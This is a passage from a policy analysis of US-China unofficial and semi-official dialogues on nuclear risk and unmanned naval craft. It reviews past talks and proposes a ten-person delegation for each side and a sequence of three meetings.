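The agency stopped paying for the dialogues in 2019. Fewer senior Chinese officers were coming, and American officials thought Beijing was using the meetings as a substitute for official talks. Ending them did not lead to official talks either, at least not until November 2023. Roberts still considers the dialogues a success. That is a fair judgment of their value for learning, but they did not lead to the formal negotiations the Pentagon also wanted.

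The nuclear talks resumed as Track 2 in Shanghai in March 2024, when about half a dozen American scholars and former officials met Chinese analysts, including several former officers. The Americans asked what China would do if it were losing a conflict over Taiwan. According to Dawn's *US, China hold first informal nuclear talks in 5 years, eyeing Taiwan* (2024), which carries a Reuters report, the Chinese said Beijing would not threaten to use nuclear weapons over Taiwan because it was sure of winning without them, which left the question unanswered. They did not discuss details of China's nuclear build-up. The American organiser was preparing a private report for the US government, so the assurances could reach officials, but China suspended the official consultation that July.

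The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue on AI and national security, which began in 2019, has produced the two separate glossaries and the 2026 proposals by Sisson and Jiang. Brookings published the proposals as an American and a Chinese perspective, not as a joint text. The Lima statement came five years after the dialogue began, and the participants may have made its central idea more familiar in Beijing. But the Biden administration was also pressing that idea directly, so the timing does not prove that the dialogue had any influence.

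The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI)'s meetings in Beijing cover a narrower subject, fail-safe reviews. NTI's *Asia-Pacific Leadership Network–China Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2025) records that former American and Asian officials met current and former Chinese officials at the first meeting. Former senator Sam Nunn and former energy secretary Ernest Moniz led the American delegation at a later meeting in October 2025. APLN's *Pathways to Facilitate Global Fail-Safe* (2025) describes that meeting as more practical than the first because delegates compared how each country regulates such risks.

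Early in 2026 NTI also began a two-year project with the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies on managing strategic competition. NTI planned a third Beijing meeting for about October, according to NTI (2026). An undated notice about a delegation of former senior US officials probably refers to that meeting. Unlike most Track 2 talks, these exchanges have reached serving Chinese officials, but Beijing has not publicly announced a review of its own safeguards as a result.

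Some organisers brief officials on their findings. After a July 2025 dialogue in China, an American Academy of Arts and Sciences delegation met US embassy staff in Beijing and then briefed two State Department offices. *Opportunities and Challenges for U.S.-China Nuclear Arms Control and Risk Reduction* (Peach, 2026) lists talks on managing incidents at sea among the participants' suggestions. A briefing does not mean that officials adopted the idea, but they may never hear of it otherwise.

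Only delegates to official (Track 1) talks can commit their governments, and they have often just repeated existing positions. Track 1.5 talks, which mix officials and outside experts, allowed the most detailed exchanges because participants who knew the military forces could speak without committing their governments, but these talks needed steady funding and both governments' permission. Track 2 talks, among non-officials, are the easiest to sustain but have the least direct influence on government decisions. Officials can therefore discuss rules for encounters at sea directly, while the nuclear questions need Track 1.5 talks first.

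### Engineers, third countries and retired officers

Company engineers often know best how an unmanned craft fails. But they have products to sell, and under American arms-export rules, explaining defence technology to a foreigner counts as an export, for which the policy is to refuse licences for China. Export controls also complicate the participation of the obvious Chinese expert, Yan Zheping of Harbin Engineering University, because Washington has restricted exports to the university since 2020. It would be safer for government testers to attend the talks, with company engineers briefing them beforehand. Engineers could meet separately to discuss accidents that are already public, such as the collision of two American drone boats off California.

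There is a case for inviting allies, because many encounters happen in or near their waters and American promises affect their security. McKeon and Melamed, in *Engaging China to Reduce Nuclear Risks*, report that Japanese officials and experts feared that if Washington accepted the phrase "strategic stability", China might conclude that the United States would not use nuclear weapons to defend Japan. But including a Japanese delegate would give China a reason to reopen its disputes with Tokyo. Washington should keep the talks bilateral and consult Japan, South Korea, Australia and the Philippines before and after each meeting.

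Russia has a stronger claim to take part than it once did, because the Shenzhen declaration promises a dialogue among the three countries. Russia also builds nuclear-armed unmanned craft, and Beijing dislikes agreements that separate it from Moscow. But China flatly rejected three-way arms control in 2020, and McKeon and Melamed advise Washington to make clear that an invitation to bilateral talks is not an attempt to get around that refusal. NTI has suggested an unofficial workshop for the five recognised nuclear powers in 2026 or 2027. That workshop would be a better place to raise Russia's weapons than a meeting about submarines near Hainan.

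Whether serving or retired officers should take part depends on the subject. Serving operators should discuss signals and distances, since they know current practice and will have to carry out the rules. Retired officers can speculate more freely about nuclear crises, but their knowledge goes out of date quickly. The State Department raised a related objection in 2024, telling Reuters that Chinese officials compartmentalize these matters, so talks need people who can speak with authority. Retirement does not fully protect Chinese officers either, since the Party expelled Wei after he had left office. A mixed group works best for nuclear questions, with retired officers speaking first and serving officers free to listen.

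### A sample delegation and three meetings

Ten people a side would be enough. If each participant speaks for five minutes, the opening round takes an hour and 40 minutes with 20 people and six hours and 40 minutes with 80.

| Seat | United States | China | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | Pentagon deputy assistant secretary | Major general, CMC Office for International Military Cooperation | All |
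| Operations | Indo-Pacific Command | Southern Theatre Command | All |
| Interpreter | Naval and nuclear specialist | Naval and nuclear specialist | All |
| Unmanned craft | Commander of a drone unit | Navy officer who operates UUVs | 1 and 3 |
| Software | Navy test engineer | Engineer from a naval institute | 1 and 3 |
| Law | Navy lawyer | Military lawyer | 1 and 3 |
| Coast guard | Coast Guard captain | China Coast Guard captain | 1 and 3 |
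| Submarines | Retired submariner | Retired submariner | 2 and 3 |
| Nuclear command | Strategic Command | CMC Joint Staff Department, advised by the Rocket Force | 2 and 3 |
| Arms control | State Department | Foreign Ministry | 2 and 3 |

The first meeting should be a special session of the MMCA on encounters. The delegates could work through three cases, perhaps the 2016 glider seizure, a surface vessel that has lost contact with its operators and a collision at night. They would leave with a list of signals to test at sea.

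About two months later, a smaller Track 1.5 meeting would discuss the nuclear questions. Officials would attend in a private capacity, and both sides would answer the same written scenarios about craft near submarine bases and false warnings. The heads of delegation would then report to their governments on which fears the two sides share and which they dispute.

All ten would attend the third meeting, again as officials, to draft. The operators would check that the nuclear specialists had not promised anything a ship cannot do, and the lawyers and interpreters would compare the two texts line by line. Between meetings, each side needs people to analyse what it heard. Roberts thinks the earlier dialogues lost momentum partly because the Americans stopped doing this analysis.

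A prepared statement at the opening is normal, because both governments want one for the record. A delegate reading from it in reply to a question is a bad sign. The November 2025 MMCA session was more promising because the two militaries discussed "typical cases" of encounters, according to The Straits Times' *US, China held maritime security talks in Hawaii, Chinese navy says*. The Chinese navy still used its public account to criticise American patrols.

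The two sides can test their delegations before anybody travels. Each would send the other six questions and ask who will answer each one. If the other side cannot name anyone for three or more, the delegation or the questions should change. Asking where submarines patrol wastes a question because neither side will ever disclose that, but either might explain what a crew does after an impact.

Other warning signs appear during the meeting, such as when nobody has returned from the previous session or nobody present would have to carry out the rule under discussion. If a head of delegation answers a question about sonar himself, his submariner may have orders to stay quiet. The other delegation's head should then ask privately whether a written answer would be easier.
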